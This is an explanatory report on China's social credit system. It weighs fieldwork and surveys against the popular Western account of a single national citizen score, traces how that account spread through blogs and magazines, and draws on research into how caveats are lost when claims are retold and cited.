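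Lewis visited Xiamen and Fuzhou twice in the spring of 2019 with a group of students. He interviewed officials and looked at places that accepted the cities' scores. Xiamen's Bailu score, named after the city's emblem, the egret, ran from 0 to 1,000. The city calculated it only from government records, so shopping and social media posts had no effect. The formula adapted the FICO credit scoring model to different variables. It did not use machine learning, although officials in both cities said they were working on adding it.

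People with a low Bailu score missed out only on perks, such as borrowing library books without a deposit. Officials said they had no plans for penalties because they had no legal basis for them. Just over half of the residents who had signed up had used the score at least once, and 55,562 had used it to borrow books. Outside the library, Lewis's group met nobody who had heard of the score. A search of the social network Weibo up to May 2019 found 26 posts that mentioned it.

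The scoring was not transparent, though. One criterion was caring for others and giving back to society, and the app did not explain how the city measured this, so a score could be arbitrary even without AI.

### Pen, paper and a calculator

Foreign reporters visited Rongcheng, in Shandong province, more often than any other city. For the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, published in early 2019, a reporter met Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in the village of Jiakuang Majia. Yang walked around recording good deeds with pen and paper. A man who spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop got 2 points, and another who gave the village a television got 30. Each month she added up the scores on an old calculator and put red stars and flags next to people's names on a noticeboard. High scorers received rice, cooking oil and cash.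 Villagers could lose points for littering or neglecting elderly parents, but Yang said that nobody had lost any in the scheme's first year.

Few people on the streets of the city centre had heard of their scores, though the government had been promoting them for seven years. A taxi driver called the scheme propaganda that had nothing to do with people's lives. Public employees took it more seriously. A senior employee at the city hospital said she drove more carefully because traffic offences cost points, and that applicants for permanent public jobs needed at least an A.

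A magazine report that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) reprinted for a hearing gives a different impression. A 32-year-old entrepreneur told the reporter that Rongcheng's drivers now stopped at crossings, at first for fear of losing points and later out of habit. Both reports can be accurate, since people who drive or work for the state have more to lose.

Rongcheng also used its scores against petitioners. Under rules from July 2018, people lost 50 points for petitioning near important official meetings. Anyone who petitioned in "sensitive areas" of Beijing, or let foreign media use their case, dropped straight to a D rating. A man surnamed Gao was one of the first people penalized. He had sent more than 1,000 online letters about a medical dispute that had involved his mother for two decades. Officials deducted 10 points for each of 95 complaints they considered spiteful, and the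 loss of 950 points lowered his rating to a D. People with a D could not get government subsidies or apply for government jobs, and had trouble borrowing.

Gao's case is the best fieldwork evidence for the claim about dissent because a real person suffered an actual loss under a named rule. It predates Rongcheng's 2021 revision, which should have ended penalties like his.

Village schemes depend heavily on who is running them. *The village testing China's social credit system* describes Yan's 2019 visit to Yangqiao, a village of 1,200 people in Zhejiang. Households had star ratings by their front doors, and villagers had scores from 0 to 100. In the village hall, people could report neighbours for bad deeds on a digital dashboard, which also showed officials each villager's salary, cars and property. The village planned to take 5 points from anyone who practised Falun Gong, a banned spiritual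 movement. Two officials had to scramble to start the computer for Yan. The owner of a tea shop had used stickers to raise his own rating to five stars.

Such schemes are still running. In July 2026 a Chinese news site praised the village of Shuilianyu in Shandong for letting households exchange moral points for daily necessities (*Credit incentive and countryside charm*, 2026). Wang, Sun and Li (2026) describe a similar scheme for rating villagers' morality as part of a wider push to digitise rural government.

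The most recent city fieldwork appears in *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper listed for an August 2026 conference. It covers a northern city, referred to as Longshan, and draws on 2.36 million participation records from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation between 2023 and 2025. Its starting point is that the rules are supposed to treat everyone alike, but access is unequal and participation lopsided. The catalogue in Meritown showed a similar pattern.

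### What people approve of

Surveys find that most Chinese people approve of the social credit system. The political scientist Genia Kostka ran the best-known survey in 2018, with 2,209 respondents. Of these, 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and 1 per cent disapproved, according to the summary on Good Authority, a political science website. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka 2019) found that approval was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people.

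It is less clear what they were approving of. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that more than 80 per cent of respondents used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, while only 7 per cent said they were part of a local government pilot. Of the 43 per cent who lived in one of the 42 pilot areas, 11 per cent knew of the pilot. They made up a little under 5 per cent of all respondents, so the rest of the 7 per cent, perhaps a third of them, must have lived somewhere with no official pilot. Most pilot cities never gave residents a score, which helps explain the low awareness there. For most respondents, "social credit" probably meant a shopping app and a general idea of punishing people who cheat.

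The anthropologist Xinyuan Wang spent 16 months in Shanghai in 2018 and 2019 studying how people used smartphones. She spoke to about 500 people and spent at least 15 hours with roughly a third of them. In *Hundreds of Chinese citizens told me what they thought* (2019), she writes that social credit came up without her asking about it directly. Most people seemed to welcome it because they worried about fraud, unsafe food, and offenders who moved to another province and started again.

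Many of the people Wang spoke with also thought the idea of social credit came from the West. In one popular story, a Chinese graduate could not find work in a Western city because fare dodging had stayed on her credit record. Wang considers such stories untrue, but her own article repeats parts of the popular account of the system, including the predictions that everyone would get a score and that playing loud music might lower it. Her conversations are good evidence of people's hopes for the plan, but not of life under a national score, because no such score existed.

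Familiarity with the state seems to reduce support for social credit. *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, another SCCEI brief, describes a survey in which Liu found less support among Communist Party members and others with closer ties to the Party-state. These groups face the closest scrutiny under the Meritown catalogue. According to China Data Lab's *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit*, Liu surveyed only urban adults online, so the results do not cover the rural residents who fare worst under that catalogue.

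### How far to trust the interviews

Officials influenced much of what visitors saw. Rongcheng and City Z were official models, and Yangqiao was at the forefront of the project. Officials in model places have an incentive to make their schemes look busy and popular, and they can decide whom visitors meet. Researchers who stay for months have a better chance than a reporter on a short trip of seeing more than officials want to show, which is one reason to give the Meritown and Shanghai studies more weight.

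Some of the evidence is more convincing because it embarrassed the officials who gave it. City officials are supposed to show progress, and smart technology would count as progress, so they had little to gain from admitting that the personal scores in City Z hardly worked or that those in Xiamen used no machine learning.

Praise from residents is harder to weigh. Wang found that people spoke freely about politics in private, but they may be more guarded in a survey. In FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, Kostka reports that her respondents worried little about government misuse of their data, mostly because they assumed that the intelligence services could already see it. People who believe that may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) warns that Chinese opinion on surveillance is hard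 to assess objectively. Support may also depend on what respondents knew about the system. A later survey, summarised in *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, found more support among people who had learned about it mainly from state media.

Longer interviews uncovered some of the unease that polls miss. *Living with Digital Surveillance in China* (Trauth-Goik, 2023) reviews a book for which Ariane Ollier-Malaterre conducted 58 interviews. Her interviewees mostly accepted surveillance as good for the country, but many showed discomfort when she asked how they felt about being watched themselves. The sample was unusual, because half of the interviews were in English and some interviewees were foreigners. Some questions also contained mistakes. One assumed that buying alcohol could lower a person's score, a claim Trauth-Goik has seen only in foreign media,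 so anyone who answered it was reacting to the popular account.

Self-censorship would make approval look higher and cases like Gao's look rarer. It explains ignorance of the scores less well, though some people may claim not to know about them to end a conversation. In Xiamen, at least, the handful of Weibo posts suggests that the scores really were little known.

### Which of the five claims hold up

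Fieldwork found that places score residents on different scales, so the system does not yield one number. Meritown's scores start at 1,000 points and City Z's at 550, while Suzhou's run up to 200 and Yangqiao's to 100. A resident's score from one of these places would be of no use in another.

The claim that AI sets the penalties is also false in every place where researchers describe the method. Meritown uses a fixed catalogue, Xiamen a conventional formula and Jiakuang Majia a calculator. Officials said in 2019 that they wanted to add machine learning, so this finding could become outdated.

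No study found a score that drew directly on camera footage or shopping records. But Gao lost his points over letters he had sent online, and City Z's police reported people for online rumours. In both cases officials acted on what particular people had said online, which is much narrower than scoring everybody's online behaviour.

The other two claims are partly true in places. Meritown scores every adult, whether they want it or not, but few cities have a scheme. SCCEI's count of 19 is out of China's roughly 330 prefecture-level cities and regions. Suining and Meritown belong to the level below, and village schemes are smaller still, so the number of places that have tried scoring residents is probably well above 19, even if many of the scores had little effect.

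Meritown and Rongcheng both wrote penalties for petitioners into their rules, and Rongcheng applied them to Gao, who was complaining about his mother's medical treatment, not campaigning against the government. Most people such rules could penalize would, like him, be residents with a grievance that local officials had failed to settle and wanted to stop hearing about.

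## Where the popular account came from

Most of the popular account had appeared by October 2015, 16 months after the State Council issued its Planning Outline. China had no national score at the time. Bloggers and reporters had combined the government's plan with the newly launched Sesame Credit, and they described a system that gave everyone a single score and punished dissent. Later versions added cameras and AI.

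### What the 2014 plan promised

The Outline gave readers in 2014 reason to worry. The English translation on Creemers's blog, China Copyright and Media, calls for credit records on every individual in the country and a credit reporting system that "basically" covers the whole of society by 2020. It also calls for people who break trust to "meet with difficulty at every step".

The Outline's passage on the internet goes furthest. It calls for the authorities to evaluate users' online behaviour, keep credit files on them and record their "credit rank". It also calls for a blacklist of people who commit fraud, spread rumours or seriously harm others' rights online. Those listed would face limits on what they can do on the internet and be shut out of some sectors. Elsewhere, the Outline adds traffic offences to people's files.

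These passages give some support to the claims that the system covers everyone, uses online data and, through the clause on rumours, punishes dissent, but less to the claim that it gives each person a single score. The Outline calls for rankings of many occupations, including lawyers, teachers, journalists, tour guides and vets, but the passage contains no formula for combining them and names no office to do it. The passages on individuals and internet users mention neither cameras nor AI.

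The Outline also calls for uniform "social credit coding systems" for people and organisations, a technical clause that may have caused confusion. The codes are identification numbers, like those on identity cards, but an English reader could easily mistake a "social credit code" for a score.

### The first reports of a score

The earliest traceable report that every citizen would get a score comes from the Dutch daily *de Volkskrant*, which also published it in English. Users of the forum MetaFilter were quoting it on 5 May 2015, in a thread called *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015). The newspaper reported that the government was giving each of 1.3 billion citizens a score based on finances, criminal record and social media behaviour, and that from 2020 every adult should, "besides his identity card, have such a credit code". The word "code" suggests that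 the reporter or a translator had mistaken the Outline's identification number for a rating.

De Volkskrant noted that the Chinese press had presented the system as limited and mostly about finance. Creemers told the newspaper that the government also wanted to evaluate behaviour in other areas, and that citizens might rate their doctors and professors, as Americans already did. His reading of the Outline was sound, but the Outline was a plan, and the article described a system that the government was "currently implementing".

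MetaFilter's users went further. The first commenter asked whether this was really so different from an ordinary credit score, but within half an hour others had brought up *1984*, two science-fiction novels from the 1960s and 1970s, and "cyberpunk dystopia".

The claim about dissent appeared in the same months and, unlike the claim about a score, started from something in the Outline. *The Great Database of China*, published on the American technology blog Techdirt, set the de Volkskrant report beside the Outline's clause on rumours and called the clause chilling. On 8 July, Lagerkvist (2015), a professor of Chinese in Sweden, warned that people with the wrong opinions might be unable to use their credit cards.

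### One blog post and its copies

The numerical score in the popular account came from Sesame Credit, whose scores run from 350 to 950. In October 2015 Rick Falkvinge, who founded Sweden's Pirate Party, described Sesame Credit as a universal political score in *In China, Your Credit Score Is Now Affected By Your Political Opinions*. The post appeared on the blog of Private Internet Access, a company that sells software for private browsing. Most of his claims can be traced to something narrower.

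| Falkvinge's claim | Probable origin |
|---|---|
| Everybody has a score from 350 to 950 | Sesame Credit's scale for its own customers |
| A score of 700 speeds up a Singapore travel permit, and 750 a European visa | Sesame Credit's rewards |
| Friends who criticise the government lower your score | A China Daily Asia line that Sesame Credit used data on "interaction with friends" |
| Anybody can look up anybody's score | Credit China's published blacklists |
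| The score will be compulsory from 2020 | The Outline's target date |
| People who misbehave cannot become officials, reporters, chief executives or statisticians | The Outline's list of occupations that need credit records |

The last row is the most telling, because few people would include statisticians in a list of powerful jobs, but the Outline lists them with public servants, company representatives and journalists. Falkvinge, or whoever he relied on, seems to have turned a list of people the government wanted to keep records on into a list of jobs it would deny to others.

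The table does not explain the post's central claim, that unapproved political opinions lower the score. The Outline's clause on rumours could have suggested it, but that clause provides for a blacklist and has nothing to do with Sesame Credit.

The story reached a wider public through the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. Stanley (2015) listed the main points of the new system in *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans*, published on 5 October. He didn't name his main source in the text, but his list matches Falkvinge's post down to the visa thresholds, the Shanghai stock market crash and the "almost 100,000" people who had boasted of their scores online. He also dropped some of the hedging. Falkvinge had written that Sesame Credit, "or something very like it", would become compulsory, while Stanley wrote that the government had announced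 it would make the score itself compulsory by 2020.

Stanley argued that the Soviet Union had once given Americans a vivid example of what surveillance could lead to, and he hoped that the Chinese system would become "household knowledge" and do the same. He saw no chance that the American government would openly launch such a programme soon, but he worried that airline passenger lists and private credit scoring would drift in that direction.

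On 8 October Stanley added an update saying that readers had questioned his source and that he wished he had been more explicit about how little he knew of its accuracy. By then others had copied the list. Computerworld, an IT magazine, had told its readers on 7 October that every Chinese citizen "is being assigned a credit score". On 9 October Forno (2015), in *Orwellian Citizen Score, China's credit score system, is a warning for Americans*, forwarded that summary to a security mailing list without mentioning the doubts.

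Other websites made the claim look better supported than it was. Techdirt's *China Looks To Quell Dissent With 'Citizen Scores'* repeated the ACLU's list, and Inverse's *The Chinese Government Is Suppressing Dissent Through Crappy Credit Scores* named Falkvinge as its source. O'Neill, in *China's new credit reports are the government's latest censorship tool*, credited Kit, a Swedish news site, and wrote that Credit China and Sesame Credit both released the scores. Falkvinge is Swedish and Lagerkvist's warning first appeared in Swedish, so the idea of a political score may have taken shape in Sweden before it reached English readers. A reader of all these articles could have counted five or six independent reports when there were perhaps one or two.

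### Magazines, cameras and AI

Newspapers with correspondents in China were more careful, though often not in their headlines. The Los Angeles Times' *China prepares to rank its citizens on 'social credit'* (22 November 2015) quoted Creemers, who said that much of the data collection was meant to fix bad government, from pollution to corruption in schools, but that the state would have many chances to abuse it. It also mentioned American insurers that give discounts to customers who share fitness-tracker data.

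A year later, *China's plan to organize its society relies on 'big data' to rate everyone* (2016) quoted a vice-chairman of the NDRC as saying that swindlers had to face consequences for fraud. It also quoted Creemers, who described visions of a perfect future as a large part of China's political theatre. On that view, the Outline was partly a performance, and its targets were poor evidence of what would exist in 2020.

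*The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, singles out two of The Economist's headlines from 2016, "China invents the digital totalitarian state" and "China's digital dictatorship", as the most hyperbolic in the Western press. According to the essay, the magazine had only months earlier praised lenders in developing countries for judging borrowers by psychological tests and personal digital data.

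In 2017 the story moved into long magazine features. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) summarised an October feature in Wired's British edition as describing a plan to launch a system for rating citizens' trustworthiness in 2020. A December feature in Wired's American edition popularised a remark by Lucy Peng, chief executive of Sesame Credit's parent company, that the score would leave bad people with nowhere to go. She was promoting a commercial product, but the remark sounds like government policy in an article that conflates Sesame Credit with the government's system.

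*China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone*, an article in The Atlantic, quoted Falkvinge's 2015 post but attributed it only to "one internet privacy expert", who warned that China was "selectively breeding its population to select against the trait of critical, independent thinking". In the post, Falkvinge had gone on to say that he doubted this was the main purpose. Because the article did not name him, readers could not see that the warning came from the blog of a company with a product to sell. Two and a half years after the first post, that company, Private Internet Access, returned to the theme in *China is breeding its population to select for governmental obedience* and noted that it had been among the first to write about the score.

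Falkvinge and Stanley had not mentioned cameras. By July 2019, according to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), articles were appearing almost daily that described the system as drawing on facial recognition cameras, online shopping and social media. The Xinjiang crackdown probably helped to link social credit with surveillance cameras. In 2018, reporters and Human Rights Watch described police checkpoints, iris scans and facial recognition cameras there, along with a database whose algorithms rated residents as safe or unsafe. *The Global Age of Algorithm* covers all this in an essay on social credit. It states that the Xinjiang database was not the government's social credit system, but a hurried reader could miss the distinction because the essay also argues that the two share the same logic and predicts that rating systems will "inevitably" sit at the centre of surveillance.

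The claim that AI sets the penalties has no clear first source. Stanley wrote of "algorithmic sorting" in 2015, the press wrote of "big data" in 2016, and Sesame Credit did use algorithms that outsiders could not inspect. These, together with reports from Xinjiang, were enough to suggest that a machine was judging people, though nobody had documented one in the social credit system.

### Four mistakes that keep coming back

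Later writers kept mistaking the private score for the state's. *The Social Credit System*, a journal article by Vochelet, describes the state system as having a scale from 350 to 950 points that converts into letter grades. The point range is Sesame Credit's, and the letters resemble those of city schemes such as Rongcheng's. No single programme used both in the way the article describes.

Writers also mistook local pilots for a national programme. CCAS's *China-Security*, a digest from an Indian think tank, begins with Hangzhou and more than three dozen other local governments that were testing ratings. Its next sentence describes the programme as covering all 1.4 billion citizens, as well as foreign residents, by 2020. The offences it lists, such as fare dodging, jaywalking and neglecting one's parents, were local ideas that other cities did not have to adopt.

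A third mistake was to treat the Outline's 2020 target as a launch date. *Blending Fact and Fiction*, from ChinaTalk, a Dutch website about China, shows how hard this was to stop. A journalist from the Belgian newspaper De Morgen rang the site's author, who told him that no such scoring system existed and that people were confusing it with Sesame Credit. The next day, the journalist's article opened by saying that China would track the trustworthiness of all its citizens through a points system, starting in 2020.

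Finally, writers treated separate camera systems as part of social credit. Private Internet Access' *Is China's Social Credit System Really Orwell's Big Brother?* (2023) explains Sharp Eyes, the police video programme, under a heading about how the social credit score works, and also mentions cameras used to catch and publicly shame jaywalkers. Such cameras exist, but the article doesn't show that their footage goes into anybody's credit record. The mistake also makes the police programmes, which MERICS (2021) judged to have advanced rapidly, look less important than they are.

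*China Social Credit System, Punishments and Rewards Explained* (Ma, 2018), published in Business Insider, contained several of these mistakes. Ma wrote that the state was setting up a ranking of its whole population by a secret method, and her examples of offences were bad driving, smoking in the wrong place, posting fake news and buying too many video games. Real rules do punish smoking on trains and spreading rumours, but the video game example comes from the 2015 reports on Sesame Credit. The method was not secret in the cities that did score people, several of which published catalogues of points.

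### How many people are on the list?

Figures about the system are as unreliable as descriptions of it. One circulating figure is that about 17,400 individuals were blacklisted in 2019. But the Supreme People's Court announced that by 2020 about 7.51 million people who had defaulted on court judgments had met their obligations and come off its list, and that they made up half of everyone it had listed. Viola Zhou reported the announcement in Vice as about 7.5 million people having honoured court orders.

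If 7.51 million was half of everyone the court had listed, the total was about 15 million by then, and roughly 7.5 million were still on the list. Private Internet Access cites a Chinese government figure of 13 million people deemed untrustworthy in 2019, which fits a running total that later reached about 15 million. MERICS's count for the model cities, scaled up to the whole country, gives about seven million, close to the number still listed.

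Different units could explain part of this gap. Chinese agencies often count person-times, so a debtor who ignored three judgments might count as three. If the court's 15 million counted listings, the number of people would be lower. But for that number to be 17,400, each person would need an average of about 860 listings. The smaller figure must therefore be wrong or measure something else, perhaps one of the minor blacklists or a short period. No known official statistic supports it, so it is not useful as a national total.

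Private Internet Access gives an even larger number for how many people the system covers, citing 1.02 billion individuals in the central bank's data. These are people with a file at the Credit Reference Center. Someone who searches for the number of people "in" the social credit system can thus find 17,400, 13 million or 1.02 billion. The 13 million figure is the closest to a count of people the system has punished, though even that includes many who had since paid and left the list.

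The NDRC reported that by June 2019 ticket systems had refused 26.82 million air tickets and 5.96 million high-speed rail tickets to people on blacklists. These figures count refusals, so a blacklisted businessman who tries to book ten flights in a year adds ten to the total. They can't be counts of people, since the number of air tickets alone is about twice the 13 million people whom the government had deemed untrustworthy.

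Even as a count of refusals, the figures are hard to interpret. In July 2019 alone, 2.56 million air tickets were refused, but only 90,000 high-speed train tickets. The rail ban covers only certain high-speed seats, which explains some of the difference, but a ratio of 28 to 1 is odd in a country where far more people travel by rail than by air. The airline system might count every failed attempt to book, while the railway counts something narrower. Without the counting rules, nobody can work out how many journeys the blacklists prevented.

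Private Internet Access correctly counts flights, not people, when it reports that more than 17 million were denied by 2019. But it wrongly attributes the refusals to poor social credit, and it gives eating on trains or driving badly as typical offences rather than ignoring court judgments.

### How common was the popular account?

No published study seems to have measured how much of the foreign coverage was wrong, though some have examined related questions. Measuring it would require a defined sample of articles from particular newspapers and years, and coders to check each one for claims such as the existence of a national score.

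Research summarised by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions included a manual analysis of 646 news items mentioning social credit from China's three most important state media outlets. Steinhardt and Göbel (2026), in *Protecting society from itself*, hand-coded more than 1,500 Chinese social media posts to see how people justified the system. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, ran an experiment with 1,600 people in China that compared Western and Chinese framings of the system. They describe the Western framing as one of repressive surveillance, but they tested how it affects Chinese readers and did not measure how often foreign journalists use it.

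Statements about "most" Western media, including the one in *The Global Age of Algorithm*, therefore rest on impressions, as does the remark in *Global AI Ethics* that articles with the usual errors appeared almost every day. The examples from 2015 to 2018 show where particular claims came from and that well-known outlets printed them. These examples were easy to find because they were mistaken. A careful article on court debtors would have attracted less notice, then or now.

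### Corrections and their limits

Corrections started within days, with Stanley's update. The next important ones came from Daum, who published his first detailed rebuttal on China Law Translate in January 2017. Horsley then wrote an article answering Mike Pence. In 2019 Wired, whose features had helped to spread the story, ran a correction by Louise Matsakis. *Global AI Ethics*, from the same year, rejected the claims about a national score, cameras and AI in one sentence. MERICS published its correction in March 2021.

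Foreign reporters relied on Creemers's translation and interviews, but he consistently described a more limited system than the headlines did. In Asia Society's *This Is Probably the First Time*, he calls it mainly a way to strengthen enforcement of existing rules. He says he would change his mind if he saw large-scale data sharing with private companies, full integration across the country, or a system that went beyond existing law and began making its own decisions. Few other commentators have committed to tests that can be checked later.

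Some corrections contained their own mistakes. *The Global Age of Algorithm* warns against confusing Sesame Credit with the government's pilots, but it predicts that the national system will use big data to rate individuals. It also says that internet companies had received licences for their pilots, when the central bank had only invited them to apply.

In 2023, Private Internet Access published a new article at the web address of Falkvinge's 2015 post, so old links to the post now lead to the new article. The article states that people wrongly imagine an all-powerful AI that scores every action, and describes scattered local experiments. But it then lists buying too many video games and engaging in religious practices among the things that lower a citizen's score, and repeatedly urges readers to buy the company's software.

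Over 11 years, a claim about one company's customers came to be presented as a national law, despite the corrections. Falkvinge wrote in 2015 that buying video games lowered a person's Sesame score. Stanley copied the claim, and Computerworld applied it to every citizen. It appeared in Business Insider in 2018, in De Morgen as an "addictive video game", and in the 2023 article. In September 2026 Nesterenko told Ukrainian viewers that citizens lose points for playing video games too long.

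Later in the decade, many people learned about social credit from pictures. A widely shared graphic shows people gaining and losing points in every part of life. Vice, which doesn't identify its maker, traces it partly to the city schemes. These do publish lists of acts and points, but the graphic makes them look like one national list. Memes followed, including an image with the words "+15 social credit" that was circulating in Russia in early 2021 and spread that summer on Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. In these memes, denying the Tiananmen massacre earns 15 points and calling Taiwan a country loses 30 million. Related videos drew millions of views.

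Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium told Vice that the memes were funny but not very accurate. Many people who share them presumably know they are exaggerated, but a joke about losing points only works for someone who believes the points exist. Chenchen Zhang, a political scientist at Queen's University Belfast, sees the memes as a sign of a widening gap between how people inside and outside China perceive the country. She links them to a long tradition in Western popular culture of imagining Asia as futuristic and technologically advanced.

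The popular account was also harder to correct because some people found it useful. ChinaTalk observes that the discussion has flared up periodically since 2015, and that opponents of government data collection often cite the system as the society they don't want to live in. Their objections to a law in their own country may be sound, but they would lose a vivid argument if they gave up the Chinese example.

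Chinese state media helped to create the confusion and stand to benefit from it. Private Internet Access quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, boasting of "the world's largest social credit system", which makes many small systems sound like one. At home, the authorities want people to see the system as protection. Steinhardt and Göbel found that the authorities had some success in presenting deeper state intrusion as a defence against a society without norms. Abroad, the popular account lets officials truthfully deny that every citizen has a score without discussing the controls that Vice describes, which include closing the accounts of people who commemorate the Tiananmen crackdown and removing celebrities from the internet after accusations that they are unpatriotic.

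## How accounts change as they are retold

The story of the citizen score lost most of its qualifications as it passed from a blog to magazines, but some details, such as the video games, lasted 11 years. Laboratory experiments on retelling help explain the lost qualifications but are little help with the details that lasted. Their survival looks more like what happens when scientists copy each other's citations.

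### Passing on a message about triclosan

In a transmission-chain experiment, one person learns something and tells a second, who tells a third, and so on. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views of triclosan, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. The analysis covered up to ten people per chain.

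The researchers transcribed the conversations and picked out 61 separate pieces of information. In a typical chain, 30 of these came up in the first conversation, 13 in the next, and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. People added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Across the 15 chains, the largest losses came in the first two steps. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of dropping out at each step.

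Alarming remarks lasted longer than reassuring ones. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24 per cent of negative statements remained at the tenth position in the chain, against 11 per cent of positive ones.

Speakers passed on opinions more reliably than facts. Those who thought the chemical more dangerous tended to keep the alarming parts, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved, on average, about 45 per cent of the way from their own opinion towards the message's. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely dangerous), a listener who started at 0.3 and heard a message in which 70 per cent of the judgements were negative would end up at about 0.48. In a simulated group whose members all started out worried, even a balanced message soon became alarming and confirmed their view.

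A later experiment of the same kind covered topics including nuclear power and food additives. Knowing the subject protected people somewhat, but seeing the original information again did not undo the bias. If news readers behave the same way, sending them back to the State Council's Outline would correct few of them.

Several things limit how far these results apply to journalism. The participants spoke from memory, while a journalist can reread a source and link to it. Each heard the message from one person, while a magazine feature reaches thousands at once. They also knew almost nothing about triclosan, but most readers of stories about China already have a view of its government, which should make the distortion stronger. The last speakers were more alarmed and knew less than the first, but the experiment can't show that they were more wrong, because the chemical's real risk is uncertain.

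The clearest difference is that spoken retellings lost nearly all the details, whereas a writer can copy a detail such as "video games" from a web page without having to remember it. Hedges are easier to lose in print, because a sentence still reads well without them.

Suppose, for illustration, that each writer who retells a story has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a certain caveat, independently of the others. The chance that the caveat survives five retellings is then about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The 80 per cent rate matches the later steps of the triclosan chains, but nobody has measured the rate for news articles. Writers can also check the original and put a caveat back. If one in ten of those who receive the story without the caveat restores it, the chance that the fifth version has it rises to about 45 per cent.

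### How a hypothesis became a fact in print

Scientific papers are a better comparison, since their writers have the sources in front of them and must name them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one claim through the medical literature. The claim was that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations among them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

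Only ten of the papers contained the experimental data that mattered most. Four of them, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these data. Other writers left out the critical results, and nobody published a rebuttal of them.

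Review articles also had a large influence. Greenberg counted "citation paths", the routes by which a reader could follow references from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. One review article, which contained no original data, lay on 63 per cent of the paths. Four reviews by the same research group accounted for 95 per cent. Path counts can be misleadingly large, though, because a single new citation can create many paths. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, while the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold.

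Some hypotheses came to be stated as fact through citation alone. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper stated flatly that the deposits come first and cited the earlier one as support. Of the 37 citations supporting some version of this idea, nine led to papers that did not discuss the timing. The writers could have looked up the original at any point, so access to sources is not enough to preserve a caveat. Falkvinge's "or something very like it" disappeared from the ACLU's version in much the same way.

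Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant applications that relied on the claim, and found distorted citations in eight of them. Applicants needed a strong hypothesis based on published work, so repeating the accepted view helped them win funding. Journalists have different incentives, but a story that other outlets have run is easier to sell to an editor than a correction of it.

Greenberg's study was limited to a single claim in his own field. He studied how people came to believe the claim but did not test whether it was true. He also had to judge what each citation meant, though a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers.

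Other researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes a citation network built around 51 follow-up studies. An article that questioned the operation received only two citations. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a study of research on swimming pools and childhood asthma, reports that five of the six most-cited authors belonged to the same research group.

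The largest of these studies is also the most relevant to social credit. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, examined 3,693 documents behind the familiar claims that irrigated farming produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 per cent of freshwater withdrawals. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the citation paths ended in documents that had no supporting data or didn't contain the figure. The earliest source they could trace for the 40 per cent figure estimated, years in advance, how much of the grain supply would have to come from irrigation in 2000. Only one document in the network cites it, so it probably had little direct influence. Still, a projection about grain came to be repeated as a present-day fact about all crops, much as the Outline's 2020 target came to be reported as a launch date.

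Puy and colleagues also found that academic writers turned uncertain claims into certain ones on 9 per cent of the paths, but made definite claims more cautious on about 8 per cent. A badly sourced figure can also be roughly right. The researchers' own calculations put irrigation's share of water withdrawals between 45 and 90 per cent, a range that includes the usual 70. Poor sourcing was a reason to doubt the citizen score in 2015, but it took evidence from rules, official records and fieldwork to show that no national score existed.

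Nobody could copy Greenberg's method exactly for the press, because news articles rarely list their sources. But a researcher could collect every article containing the claim that each Chinese citizen has a score, note the sources named or linked in it, and count how many of these chains of sources end at a Chinese document.

### Why people join in

Citation maps show that a claim spread, but not why people repeated it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) proposes an explanation. People tend to judge a danger by how easily examples of it come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each public mention makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more plausible, so more people mention it. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade.

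They give two motives for joining. One is informational. An editor who sees that five outlets have run the story of the citizen score concludes that there must be something in it. The other is reputational. Someone who doubts the story may keep quiet because speaking up would look like defending the Chinese government.

The two motives call for different remedies. A misinformed editor should respond to better information, while someone who privately doubts the account needs it to become safer to say so. The popular account was often copied, which fits the first motive, but there is little evidence for the second. Specialists such as Daum and Horsley published corrections under their own names, so the consequences of doubting were bearable for them, but their example doesn't show how a junior reporter might have felt.

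Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". Stanley partly fits the description, but he admitted doubts about his source within days, which someone trying to manipulate public opinion would be unlikely to do.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can benefit society. To guard against harmful ones, they suggest a scientific database that the public can easily consult and more protection for civil servants from public pressure. The social credit case gives reason to doubt that the database would help, since the story kept spreading even though English translations of the main documents were free online for years.

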